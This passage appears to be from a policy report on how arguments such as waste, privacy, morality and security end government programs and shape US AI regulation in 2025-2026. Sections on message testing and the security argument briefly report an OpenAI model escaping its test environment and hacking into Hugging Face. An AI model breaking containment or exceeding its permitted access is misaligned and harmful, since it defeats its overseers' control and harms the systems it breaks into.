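GAO's *The Clinch River Breeder Reactor* (1979) lists President Carter's reasons for ending the project: the spread of nuclear weapons, less need for breeder reactors, and a design that was obsolete, small and expensive. It also describes a stalemate that had lasted since 1977. Opponents could already argue both waste and security, but the two arguments together did not produce a majority for ending the project for another four years.

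The change was partly in who made the case. Senator Gordon Humphrey, a fiscal conservative who supported nuclear power, opened the 1983 debate by telling colleagues, "You do not have to support everything radioactive to be conservative." Facing South's *Clinch River Breeder Reactor Bagged* (1984) reported that eight senators who had supported the reactor in 1982 then voted against it, which matches the opposition's rise from 48 votes to 56. Henry Sokolski's count of 16 former supporters probably includes senators who had switched earlier.

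A second argument seems to help when it persuades people the first one could not. Environmentalists' fears about plutonium did not persuade a pro-nuclear Republican, but the cost did. A federal watchdog's doubts about the usefulness of the telephone records likewise gave members who trusted the intelligence agencies a reason to vote for reform. In both cases, the argument that won new votes was about waste. Evidence of failure or expense also helped discredit CAPPS II and the British cards, which people had attacked mainly on privacy grounds.

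Security was never the main argument against any program in the table, although it appears five times as the other argument. Legislators have heard that a technology is too dangerous to build, but usually from people who also called it expensive or immoral.

### What usually happens to programs and agencies

Several political scientists have tried to measure how often government programs end in general by following whole populations of agencies or programs.

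Herbert Kaufman started the discussion in 1976 with a book that asked whether government organizations are immortal. He compared the federal agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973 and found that only 27 had disappeared. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, calculate that this was 15 percent of the agencies that existed in 1923. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, gives a lower rate, 27 out of 421, but the 421 seem to include agencies that Kaufman counted because they existed in 1973, so 15 percent is the fairer figure.

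Even that is probably too low, because Kaufman missed every agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973. Lewis avoided this problem by using the government's official manual to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997. He found that 251 of them, or 59 percent, had ended by the close of 1997. His article gives the share as 62 percent, but The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths* has the correct figure.

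In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied federal domestic programs that began between 1971 and 2003. A podcast from the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, summarizes their estimates. In each of its first ten years, a program had a 4 to 5 percent chance of ending or changing substantially, and about a 1 percent chance of ending outright. About 15 percent ended within 20 years. Programs that survived their first decade were much more likely to continue unchanged.

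The yearly risks in the table below are approximate. For Lewis and for Boin and colleagues, they come from dividing the number of endings in each study by its organizations' combined years of existence.

| Study | What it followed | Share that ended | Risk in a typical year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | Agencies alive in 1923, until 1973 | 15 percent | 0.3 percent |
| Berry, Burden and Howell | Domestic programs begun 1971–2003 | 15 percent within 20 years | 1 percent |
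| Boin and colleagues | 63 New Deal bodies, until 2007 | 75 percent | 2.5 percent |
| Lewis | 426 agencies created 1946–1997 | 59 percent | 4 percent |

Much of the variation comes from definitions. Lewis counts an agency as ended if it lost its name, location and functions as a unit, even if its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere, which he notes is what usually happens. For example, when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, it gave the remaining duties to a new board in the Transportation Department. The Bureau of Mines was unusual because Congress eliminated its staff and most of its functions. Work therefore commonly continues elsewhere after agencies of any kind are abolished, and surveillance agencies are not especially devious in this respect.

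Lewis then estimated how much each condition multiplied an agency's chance of ending in a given year, among agencies that had survived to the same age. The risk was about 67 percent higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It roughly doubled when one party controlled both the White House and Congress, and it was about two and a half times as high in wartime, when presidents reorganize the government. Agencies created by law were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. A change of party in the House had no clear effect by itself.

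Berry, Burden and Howell also found that programs were at greater risk as the party makeup of Congress moved away from that of the Congress that created them. Kasdin and McCann (2022), in *What drives program terminations for the federal government?*, similarly found that changes in party control of Congress and the president's budget proposals affected which programs ended, while official performance ratings did not seem to. This is a problem for the waste argument, because if bad ratings do not put a program at risk, proving that it performs badly is probably not enough without a majority that already wants to end it.

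Agencies can end without a change of party in power. Boin and colleagues studied the 63 agencies that President Franklin Roosevelt's administration created between 1933 and 1936. A Democratic president and Congress abolished 83 percent of those that ended. More than half of the 63 were gone within 12 years, before Republicans won either Congress or the presidency. The eight agencies set up for emergency relief lasted about eight years on average. Some agencies end because their work is finished or because the party that created them finds a better approach, without anyone having to win an argument against them.

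### Do the arguments matter at all?

A simpler explanation for the 19 cases, suggested by these studies, is that programs end when the other party takes over, when they cost too much or when they lose a powerful sponsor, and that speeches make no difference. None of the studies recorded what opponents said, so they can't show whether this explanation is right. We can only check it against the cases.

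Changes in the party in power explain some of these decisions well. Republicans won Congress in 1994 and barred federal money for embryo research a little over a year later. Britain's opposition parties won office in 2010 and abolished identity cards. The Obama administration cancelled a border fence that the Bush administration had ordered, and President Reagan built the neutron weapons that President Carter had deferred.

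Party control explains the other cases poorly. President Nixon wanted the supersonic airliner and President Reagan wanted the Clinch River reactor, but Congress ended both, even though Republicans held the Senate when it ended Clinch River. President Carter opposed the reactor but could not stop it in his four years in office. Republicans held the White House and both chambers when Congress closed Total Information Awareness. The Clinton administration both proposed and abandoned the Clipper chip. Missile defense has survived every change of party since 1983.

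Price alone also explains little about which programs survived. The space station outlived the cheaper Super Collider, and missile defense has cost far more than both. The Policy Analysis Market and the National Data Center were cheap but were still stopped. A rising price did help critics of the collider and the Clinch River breeder reactor. By 1982, LCV reported, private companies were due to pay less than 3 percent of the cost of building and operating Clinch River.

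Government deficits may protect agencies from closure. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, argue that if closing an agency is costly, politicians should be least likely to do it when money is short. Worry about the deficit did help to end the Super Collider, but stopping a half-built machine saves money almost immediately. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* put the cost of closing Clinch River at $175 million or more, compared with another $1.5 billion to finish it. For this reason, the waste argument probably works better against construction projects than against permanent offices.

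The loss of a sponsor explains only one case, the Super Collider, and that only partly. Texas, its home state, lost a president and the chairman of the Senate Finance Committee in January 1993, when George H. W. Bush left office and Lloyd Bentsen joined Clinton's cabinet, but the House had already voted against the collider in 1992. Senators Magnuson and Jackson were still powerful when the Senate refused money for the supersonic airliner, and Howard Baker was still the Senate's Republican leader when it ended Clinch River in his home state. Congress still closed John Poindexter's office after he resigned.

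Party control and sponsors seem to help decide who gets a chance to end a program, while arguments seem to help decide whether members outside the usual opposition join in. If so, arguments mattered more where the president's own party split, as with Clinch River and Total Information Awareness, than in cases like the British identity cards, where the election winners had already promised repeal.

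Presidents may also be gaining power to end programs without persuading Congress. PBS News' *Trump administration uses rare authority to claw back nearly $1B in spending* (2026) reported in September that the administration had cancelled nearly $1 billion that Congress had approved, mostly for health department programs serving refugees and unaccompanied minors. If this becomes routine, a program's critics will have more reason to lobby the White House instead of seeking votes in Congress.

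### How much 19 cases can show

These success rates are a poor basis for predicting the next fight. Opponents stopped 79 percent of the programs in the table, while only about 15 percent of ordinary domestic programs ended within 20 years. The difference is mostly because the table omits attacks that failed without much notice. We also don't know which arguments the organizers of those attacks used.

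The success rates also don't show that any frame worked better than the others. If each argument had the same 79 percent chance of stopping a program, we would expect about 5.5 successes for waste, 5.5 for privacy and 4 for morality. The actual numbers are 5, 6 and 4.

Reasonable people could also classify the cases differently. The government abandoned CAPPS II after it failed nearly all of its auditors' tests, and Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records after a watchdog found them useless. If we count both as waste cases, critics of waste succeed 7 times out of 9 and privacy campaigners 4 times out of 5, which is nearly the same rate. Anyone who sorts the cases after learning how they ended may also credit whichever argument seems to have won.

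The difference in speed is less likely to be luck. All four successes for moral arguments came faster than all five for arguments about waste, and the odds of that ordering arising by chance are 1 in 126. But this calculation ignores the size of the programs, which may explain the difference.

The finding about security defenses is statistically weaker. If the defense made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 7 percent of the time, and that assumes we had picked the cases blindly and chosen the comparison in advance. The finding has outside support, since agencies usually keep a function after losing the organization that performed it. A fair ranking of the frames would need a sample of programs drawn before anyone knew their outcomes, and readers who classified the arguments without knowing those outcomes.

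## What do experiments on legislators and voters show?

Experiments avoid the main weakness of a list of 19 cases, because researchers randomly assign who hears which argument. If the groups then behave differently, the argument is very probably the reason. Political scientists have run such experiments on voters and on state legislators, who are more numerous and easier to reach than members of Congress. The framing of an argument made little difference to legislators. Evidence that a bill had a flaw mattered more, and so did the identity of the person presenting it. Voters responded to warnings about AI and jobs, but one team found that the effect had disappeared about two months later.

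### Emails to state legislators

For *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021. Some offices got a story, some got expert information with a fact sheet, and the rest got only background on the think tank. Half of the emails in each group presented AI as a matter of technological competition and half as an ethical problem. One story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software.

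The researchers recorded link clicks, webinar registrations and webinar attendance. Compared with the background email, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. These are relative increases, so if ten of every hundred offices had responded to the background email, three or four more would have responded to a story.

Legislators were as interested in the emails about ethics as in the ones about competition, and Schiff and Schiff add that this was true whatever their party. In this report's terms, the competition emails came close to a security frame, while the ethics emails drew on privacy and morality. The result shows that legislators were equally willing to read about both, but they might still have preferred one when it came to passing a law. The study also took place before ChatGPT, when few state legislators had a position on AI. Democrats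 have since been more likely than Republicans to support consumer protections on AI.

Research on substance use gives some support to the finding about stories. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention* describes five randomized trials, but the researchers wrote only to legislators who had already championed the issue.

### Do the public's frames reach Congress?

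Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, looked at whether members of Congress pick up the public's way of talking about AI. He collected 4.9 million public Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, and 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress. He used keyword lists to mark the messages that mentioned innovation, ethics or international competition, then tested whether Congress posted more in weeks when the public did.

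The table shows how much congressional messages rose, relative to their weekly average, when public messages on the same theme rose by one standard deviation, a typical week-to-week swing. The last column gives the probability of seeing a link at least that strong by chance.

| Theme | Rise in Congress's messages | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| All messages about AI | 22 percent | 0.3 percent |
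| Innovation | 20 percent | 1.5 percent |
| Ethics | 13 percent | 15 percent |
| Competition | 4 percent | 73 percent |

Schiff concludes that public discussion of AI influenced Congress when it concerned AI in general or its economic side, but not when it concerned ethics. The ethics finding is uncertain because members of Congress posted only about 400 messages on ethics in three years, too few to tell a 13 percent effect from a 20 percent effect or from none. People who used the hashtag were also probably more enthusiastic about the technology than most voters, and they and members of Congress may have been reacting to the same news.

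Members of Congress took up the ethics frame anyway, and its share of their AI messages rose from almost none to about half in three years. Its share of the public's messages rose only from 5 or 6 percent to 8 percent, so members must have got the frame mostly from other sources, perhaps newspapers, academics or advocacy groups. *How Do State Lawmakers Decide What to Prioritize?* (2025), from New York University's research center CSMaP, reports that state legislators follow politically engaged partisans in their own state more closely than they follow other constituents.

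### Briefings that changed support for bills

In *Legislating while Learning* (2018), Adam Zelizer measured whether legislators would publicly support a bill, which is a harder test than whether they click. The experiment took place in the lower house of a state he does not name. A staffer for the legislature's veterans' caucus individually briefed 76 legislators on four bills each, which Zelizer had picked at random from a list of 16. The staffer explained the problem each bill addressed, its cost and how it would change the law, but did not discuss which politicians or interest groups supported it.

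Legislators cosponsored 13.5 percent of the bills they had heard about in a briefing and 8.1 percent of the others. Almost all of the increase came from legislators who often cosponsored the same member's other bills, so the briefings widened the gap in cosponsorship between likely supporters and everyone else.

The briefings on one bill pointed out a serious drafting error. The sponsor corrected it before the vote, but the legislators who had heard about it remained wary. Among legislators who were not briefed on the bill, 93 percent voted for it, and support was about 17 points lower among those who were. The size of the effect is very uncertain because only about 20 legislators were briefed and Zelizer singled out this bill after the fact. Still, this is experimental evidence about a real roll-call vote, and the argument that changed votes was practical, much like the watchdog's finding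 that the NSA's telephone records were nearly useless.

Arguments also spread between colleagues. Legislators who shared an office with someone who had been briefed on a bill also became more likely to cosponsor it, an effect nearly 80 percent as large as that of a briefing. In another experiment, a bipartisan caucus of first-term members discussed randomly chosen bills at its meetings. Support for those bills rose, especially among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. Unlike a staffer's briefing, which had mostly moved people who were already sympathetic, discussion across party lines moved some who were not.

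The messenger mattered as well. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer 2023) reports an experiment in which a legislative staffer briefed some legislators on veterans' bills and a disabled veteran who lobbied for the cause gave others the same information. The staffer raised cosponsorship by about 4 points, and the veteran had no detectable effect. The groups were small, with 29 legislators for the staffer and 24 for the veteran. But lobbyists' information also made no difference in three experiments in another state, in which lobbyists for colleges emailed about 200 legislators and asked them to tweet in support of education funding. In the last of these, no legislator tweeted. Opponents of the Clinch River reactor had likewise gained votes once a pro-nuclear conservative made their case.

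### Moral reframing

Speakers who lack the right messenger can try appealing to the audience's values. The psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer call this moral reframing. They draw on the theory that liberals judge political questions mainly by harm and fairness, while conservatives give more weight to loyalty, authority and purity. In experiments they published in 2015, conservatives became more favorable to same-sex marriage after reading that gay couples were patriotic Americans, and liberals became more favorable to military spending after reading that the armed forces help poor people get ahead.

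People rarely argue this way without prompting. Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write an argument for same-sex marriage that would persuade conservatives, and only 9 percent appealed to conservative values. Conservatives did no better when they were asked to persuade liberals.

Later results are mixed. In 2023 Willer, Jan Voelkel and Joseph Mernyk reported experiments with more than 4,000 Americans in which a candidate with a left-wing economic program won more support by defending it in terms of family, patriotism and tradition. But in 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and their colleagues published a test of 11 ways to encourage action on climate change, with about 59,000 people in 63 countries. One of them, a message about loyalty, authority and purity, did not come first on any of the four measures. That was a fairly weak test of the theory, because the researchers showed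 the message to both liberals and conservatives.

Some conservatives already talk about AI in these terms. In January 2026, the Institute for Family Studies, a think tank that favors regulating AI, asked voters whether they agreed with statements by several public figures. The two that did best came from Pope Leo XIV and from Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, who said AI was working "against the working man, his liberty and his worth". Only 32 percent agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation, and 31 percent disagreed. The survey had no comparison group, so it can't show whether reading Hawley's words changed anyone's mind.

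### Which messages about AI move voters?

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 messages about the dangers of AI on 1,063 Americans. Respondents saw sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Warnings of human extinction came last overall, and last or second to last in most groups. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which suggests that security arguments can win Republican support for limiting AI as well as for building it faster.

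The method ranks messages against one another but can't show whether any of them changes opinions. Some members of the team work for a foundation that wants to mobilize the public about AI. Even so, the team reported a problem with its most successful theme. Focus group participants who worried about losing their jobs rarely connected this with politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility.

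A larger study suggests campaigners don't have to choose between warning about present and future dangers. In three experiments, Hoes and Gilardi (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025) randomly assigned 10,800 people to read headlines about AI catastrophe, the harms AI already causes, or its benefits. Respondents were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe, and reading about catastrophe did not reduce that worry.

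Political consultants have tried combining everyday concerns about AI with warnings of disaster. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups of liberal and conservative men and women who rated messages as they heard them. The firm found that all four groups responded well to a story that began with jobs, data centers and children, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, and ended with the possibility of disaster. A real incident may make loss of control seem less abstract than the extinction warnings that did badly in 2025. But the study had no comparison group, so it can suggest a message but can't measure how many votes that message would move.

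The best evidence on jobs comes from Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, including 3,979 Americans. Some read an invented politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about AI and automation, and the rest read no statement. Among those who read no statement, 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene and 45 percent said they would sign one of three petitions. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

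| Statement | Wants politicians to intervene | Mentions job losses as a reason | Would sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |

The effects did not differ significantly between left and right. The pessimistic statement increased concern about jobs mostly among people who had started out optimistic. But it did not make people more willing to act, and the 2,991 people who took a second survey two months later no longer differed by what they had read.

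Voters in both parties seem receptive to limits on AI before anyone tries to persuade them. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans think the government has done too little to regulate it. Privacy may be an underused argument. In a Fox News poll, 63 percent of voters said AI mostly hurts privacy and 13 percent said it helps, a wider gap than on jobs (Balara 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*). Trippenbach and colleagues did not include privacy or surveillance among their themes, so their ranking doesn't show how well such a message would work.

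Rivalry with China is the usual argument against strict AI rules. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found in April 2026 that most voters would choose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead, though Republicans were more opposed to regulation. Answers to such questions depend heavily on wording. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticizes another poll for making people choose between helping workers and letting technology companies profit while eliminating jobs. ITIF is a think tank that generally wants lighter technology regulation, but its complaint is fair because few people would choose the second option and few bills offer Congress such a simple choice.

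### From a survey answer to a vote

In the study by Battiston and colleagues, about 43 percent of all respondents said they would sign a petition, but only about 3 percent of all respondents signed one. The petition link came at the end of the survey, which probably lost some willing signers, but signing a petition is much easier than calling a member of Congress.

Legislators' clicks are an even weaker guide to their votes. Clicking a link commits a legislator to nothing, and a staff member may have done it. Cosponsoring a bill is a public commitment, and legislators do it selectively. A roll-call vote is public too, but by then party leaders have usually settled which bills come up and what else is in them. For example, the House vote that ended Total Information Awareness was on a whole defense bill, so no survey question about data mining could have predicted it. Only six of the 16 bills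 in Zelizer's study reached the floor, and only one of those drew any votes against it. A briefing that wins more cosponsors may therefore never change a vote, although the extra cosponsors could help a bill get to the floor.

Voters' opinions also matter less to legislators when few people base their vote on them. Trippenbach and colleagues found that the public ranks AI well below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. A legislator can ignore a large majority on such an issue if a few organized groups care about it much more.

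### When the other side answers

Most of these tests expose people to one side at a time, which rarely happens in politics. In experiments published in 2007, Dennis Chong and James Druckman had people read arguments about a plan to limit urban growth. Earlier participants had found some of these arguments strong (preserving open space, or the economic cost) and others weak. A strong argument changed opinions when people read it alone, but the effects largely cancelled out when they read strong arguments from both sides. Repeating a weak argument did little to help it, and a weak argument could backfire when people read it alongside a strong one from the other side.

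Battiston and colleagues' balanced statement is a rough test of this for AI, because it combined the hopes and fears from the other two statements. If the two sides had counted equally, it should have raised support for intervention by about 2 points, halfway between the effects of the optimistic and pessimistic statements. It raised support by 4 points, so the warning about jobs still outweighed the case for optimism, though it had less effect than it did alone.

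*Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, 2025) reports a survey of 1,202 adults who read arguments for and against regulation that experts on each side had reviewed. Between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against regulating AI that makes important decisions about people convincing, including the warning that caution would hurt innovation. But 77 to 84 percent found the arguments in favor convincing. After reading them, 79 percent favored requiring such systems to pass a government test before use, including 84 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats, so support among independents must have been lower.

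The security argument also failed to win a majority against limits in that survey. Most respondents found it convincing that a treaty banning autonomous weapons could give enemies an advantage, but 74 percent still supported the treaty, down from 81 percent a year earlier. Since everyone read both sides, we can't tell from the survey how much either argument changed opinions.

The order of the arguments also matters. In experiments that Chong and Druckman published in 2010, including one about the Patriot Act, people heard competing arguments days or weeks apart. Most gave more weight to the one they heard last, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. A campaign against a surveillance program can therefore persuade people for months and lose their support after one attack. The House vote on warrantless searches in June 2016, four days after the Orlando shooting, fits this pattern,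 although members who feared blame could have voted the same way without changing their opinions.

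## Which arguments have moved Congress on AI since 2025?

Arguments about protecting children have the best record in Congress on AI since 2025. They helped defeat a ban on state AI rules, by 99 votes to 1, and pass a law against sexual deepfakes. In 2026, after AI models became good at hacking, security went from being an argument against AI rules to being an argument for them. It persuaded the Trump administration within about two months, but by early December it had led only to bills in Congress, not laws.

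### The attempt to stop state AI laws

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on enforcing state and local AI laws to President Trump's tax and spending bill. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, had proposed the idea the year before, according to the Associated Press article *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, championed it. Supporters argued that 50 sets of state rules would slow American companies and help China.

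Republicans were passing the bill through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Byrd Rule bars provisions from such bills if they are mainly about policy rather than the budget, so Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition on federal money. States that wanted a share of new broadband funds would have to stop enforcing their AI rules. Inside Privacy reported that the Senate parliamentarian, who interprets the chamber's rules, accepted this version.

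Turning a dispute into a question about money helped the Dickey-Wicker rider but hurt Cruz. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that states with AI rules would lose access only to the new fund, which held $500 million. But *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (Axios, 2025) reports that opponents warned the wording put an existing $42 billion broadband program at risk. That gave governors a reason to object even if they had no opinion about AI.

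Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, opposed the proposed ban on state AI regulation. So did the Heritage Foundation, legislators from all 50 states and, by Inside Privacy's count, 40 state attorneys general. The conservative activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's show to call the ban "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", and he texted Trump to urge him to stay neutral. Parents whose children had died after online harms also wrote to Congress. One of them, Megan Garcia of Florida, has sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote that the ban would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products with impunity" (Brown and O'Brien 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

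Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most vocal Republican critic in the Senate. On June 29, she and Cruz agreed to compromise on a five-year ban that would still let states enforce laws on child sexual abuse material and on the unauthorized use of a person's voice or likeness. The second exemption was meant to preserve Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians from AI imitations.

But an exempt law still could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The Senate Commerce Committee's Democrats collected objections to the amendment on a page titled *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. There, a coalition of more than 130 groups explains that states wrote many of the exempt laws specifically to deal with AI and algorithms, so the laws burden AI systems on purpose. A company could have challenged almost any of them in court.

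Blackburn abandoned the deal on Monday night, saying it could still let the industry exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", according to the Washington Examiner's *Republican deal to limit AI regulations in GOP megabill falls apart*. She and Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who had challenged encryption export rules during the Clipper fight, offered an amendment to delete the whole provision. The Senate adopted it shortly after 4 a.m. on July 1, 2025, with Cruz voting for it and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against.

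### Which objections mattered

The opponents wanted the same vote for different reasons. The failed compromise helps to separate those reasons, because Cruz had offered to satisfy only some of their objections.

| Argument | Who made it | What they feared | Did the compromise address it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | Parents, Common Sense Media, Blackburn | Chatbot makers would face no rules | On paper |
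| Creators | Blackburn, the music industry | AI could copy voices and likenesses | On paper |
| States' rights | Governors, state legislators | Congress would block state laws without passing its own | No, though it halved the ban |
| Hostility to large technology firms | Davis, Bannon | Companies would escape accountability | No |
| Jobs | Teamsters, dockworkers' union | States could not protect workers from automation | No |

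Blackburn's main concerns were children and creators, and she accepted the deal for about a day. The exemptions might have been enough if nobody had distrusted the companies, but child-safety groups read the "burden" clause as a loophole the industry would use, and conservatives who blamed social media companies for silencing them were ready to believe it. Thierer told the Associated Press that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" was "the differentiating factor".

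IAPP's *A view from DC* gives more weight to the dispute between Cruz and Blackburn over children. The two explanations are compatible. Hostility to the companies explains why people refused to trust the exemptions, and protecting children gave senators a reason to refuse that no colleague wanted to argue against.

Opponents of the ban on state AI laws said they agreed with the argument about China, so they did not have to rebut it. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation said everyone in the conservative movement wanted to beat China but that "we have different prescriptions for doing so". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that the ban would protect technology for the military, but many of the state laws dealt with deepfakes, robocalls and chatbots, and few people could see how those laws weakened the armed forces.

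### Why 99 to 1 overstates the agreement

Cruz said afterward that the compromise would have "passed easily" if Blackburn had not backed out, and that Trump had called it a "terrific agreement". Cruz had an interest in saying so, but Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, which opposed the ban, also said the ban had looked hours earlier as though it might survive. A senator who would have voted for a five-year ban on Monday afternoon had little reason to vote for a ten-year ban on Tuesday morning, once it was certain to lose. A yes vote would have put the senator on record as siding with technology companies against bereaved parents, without saving the ban.

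Republican leaders also had more urgent worries. They could lose only one more Republican vote on the tax bill, The Washington Times (2025) reported, and they spent much of the night negotiating with Lisa Murkowski of Alaska over food stamps and Medicaid. The bill passed 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. Dropping the AI provision removed one reason for a Republican to vote against the bill. Tillis had just announced his retirement, so he was free to vote as he liked.

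The 99 senators also disagreed about what should happen next. Many who voted to remove the ban favored some preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state laws. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children, Creators, and Conservatives* (2025), Blackburn defends state laws only until Congress passes "federally preemptive legislation" such as her own Kids Online Safety Act. Cantwell said the vote would let senators work on a national framework (Gross, *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill*, 2025). Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, promised to keep trying for preemption.

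The House had passed the ten-year ban in May as part of the same enormous bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who voted for the bill, later said she had not known the ban was in it. The House vote exaggerates support for preemption, much as the Senate vote exaggerates opposition to it.

### What supporters of preemption had to offer

After the vote, supporters of preemption tried to attach it to the must-pass annual defense bill. Trump urged Congress to do so in November 2025, but Republican governors, some conservative members and most Democrats objected. In early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, conceded that the defense bill was the wrong place for it.

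Trump then signed an executive order on December 11. He told the administration to list objectionable state laws for the attorney general to challenge in court, and he threatened to withhold broadband money from states that kept them, the Associated Press reported. The order revived, without a vote, the funding threat that senators had removed from the tax bill five months earlier. But Trump also told his advisers to draft legislation that would leave state child-safety laws alone, conceding the point that had hurt Cruz most. The White House published its recommendations to Congress in March 2026, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

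Steyer complained in 2025 that the ban offered "nothing in return at the federal level". Over the next year and a half, sponsors kept offering more in return for preemption and asking the states to give up less, until some dropped preemption.

| Date | Proposal | What states would lose | What Congress would add | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Cruz's provision | Most laws aimed at AI, for ten years | Infrastructure money | Removed, 99 to 1 |
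| June 2026 | Great American AI Act | Laws on developing models, for three years | Safety reports and audits | Sponsors turned the core into a separate bill |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Laws on transparency, audits and reporting of catastrophic risks | The same, plus emergency power to halt a model | Introduced |
| September 2026 | Senate negotiators' draft | State AI laws | Duty of care and power to block models | Talks stalled |
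| December 2026 | Three new bills | Nothing stronger than the federal rules | Evaluations and power to block models | Pending |

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, joined by two more members of each party (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The draft would require the most capable AI companies to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious incidents, and licensed outside auditors would check them. In exchange, it would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

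The draft was unpopular in both parties. A commission of House Democrats opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, wrote that everyone hated the draft because it was a true compromise.

Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) calls the proposal the best federal framework anyone had offered but argues against passing it. California, New York and Illinois already had safety laws for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Bullock thought most safety and child-protection groups would accept or at least tolerate federal rules that replaced only those three laws. But he feared that courts would read the clause overriding them more broadly and strike down other state laws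 too.

### How hacking changed the security argument

Trahan wrote that she decided to support the draft because of Mythos, an AI model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organizations because it was so good at exploiting software flaws. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, Bullock reports, and Mythos gave Trahan a reason to make a deal.

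The administration's position changed more. In 2025 its officials mostly treated safety rules as an advantage for China. After Mythos, some senior officials considered requiring companies to get government approval before releasing a powerful model, as the Food and Drug Administration requires for drugs. In early June Trump signed an order for a voluntary review, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to examine new models before release. The National Security Agency leads the testing of the models' hacking ability.

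Within days the administration went much further. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the sale of sensitive technology abroad, to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use Fable 5, a public model of the same class as Mythos. Anthropic withdrew the model completely, presumably because it had no reliable way to check every user's citizenship, and restored access on July 1. At the government's request, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The Center for American Progress cites an Axios report that the administration approved a broad launch on July 8.

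Bullock calls this a licensing regime in practice. He objects that officials had to improvise with a law designed for other purposes and that Anthropic got no due process, but he does not say whether the order against the company was justified. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

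The security argument gained force between 2025 and 2026 because its supporters had a different danger to point to, not because they argued more eloquently. While the danger was that China might overtake American companies, rules looked like a handicap. Once an American model could break into computer systems, the lack of rules looked dangerous too. An outside event had strengthened an old argument, as the deficit did in the Super Collider debate. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed mandatory federal testing of advanced models in September 2025, but Congress had not acted on the proposal.

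Members of Congress still make the argument about China, so Baumgartner and colleagues would probably call this a partial reframing. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, used the incident to argue that innovation and guardrails were both "necessary to stay ahead of our adversaries". In the same month, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a bill to help companies share information about foreign attempts to copy their models (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026).

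### Three bills on frontier AI

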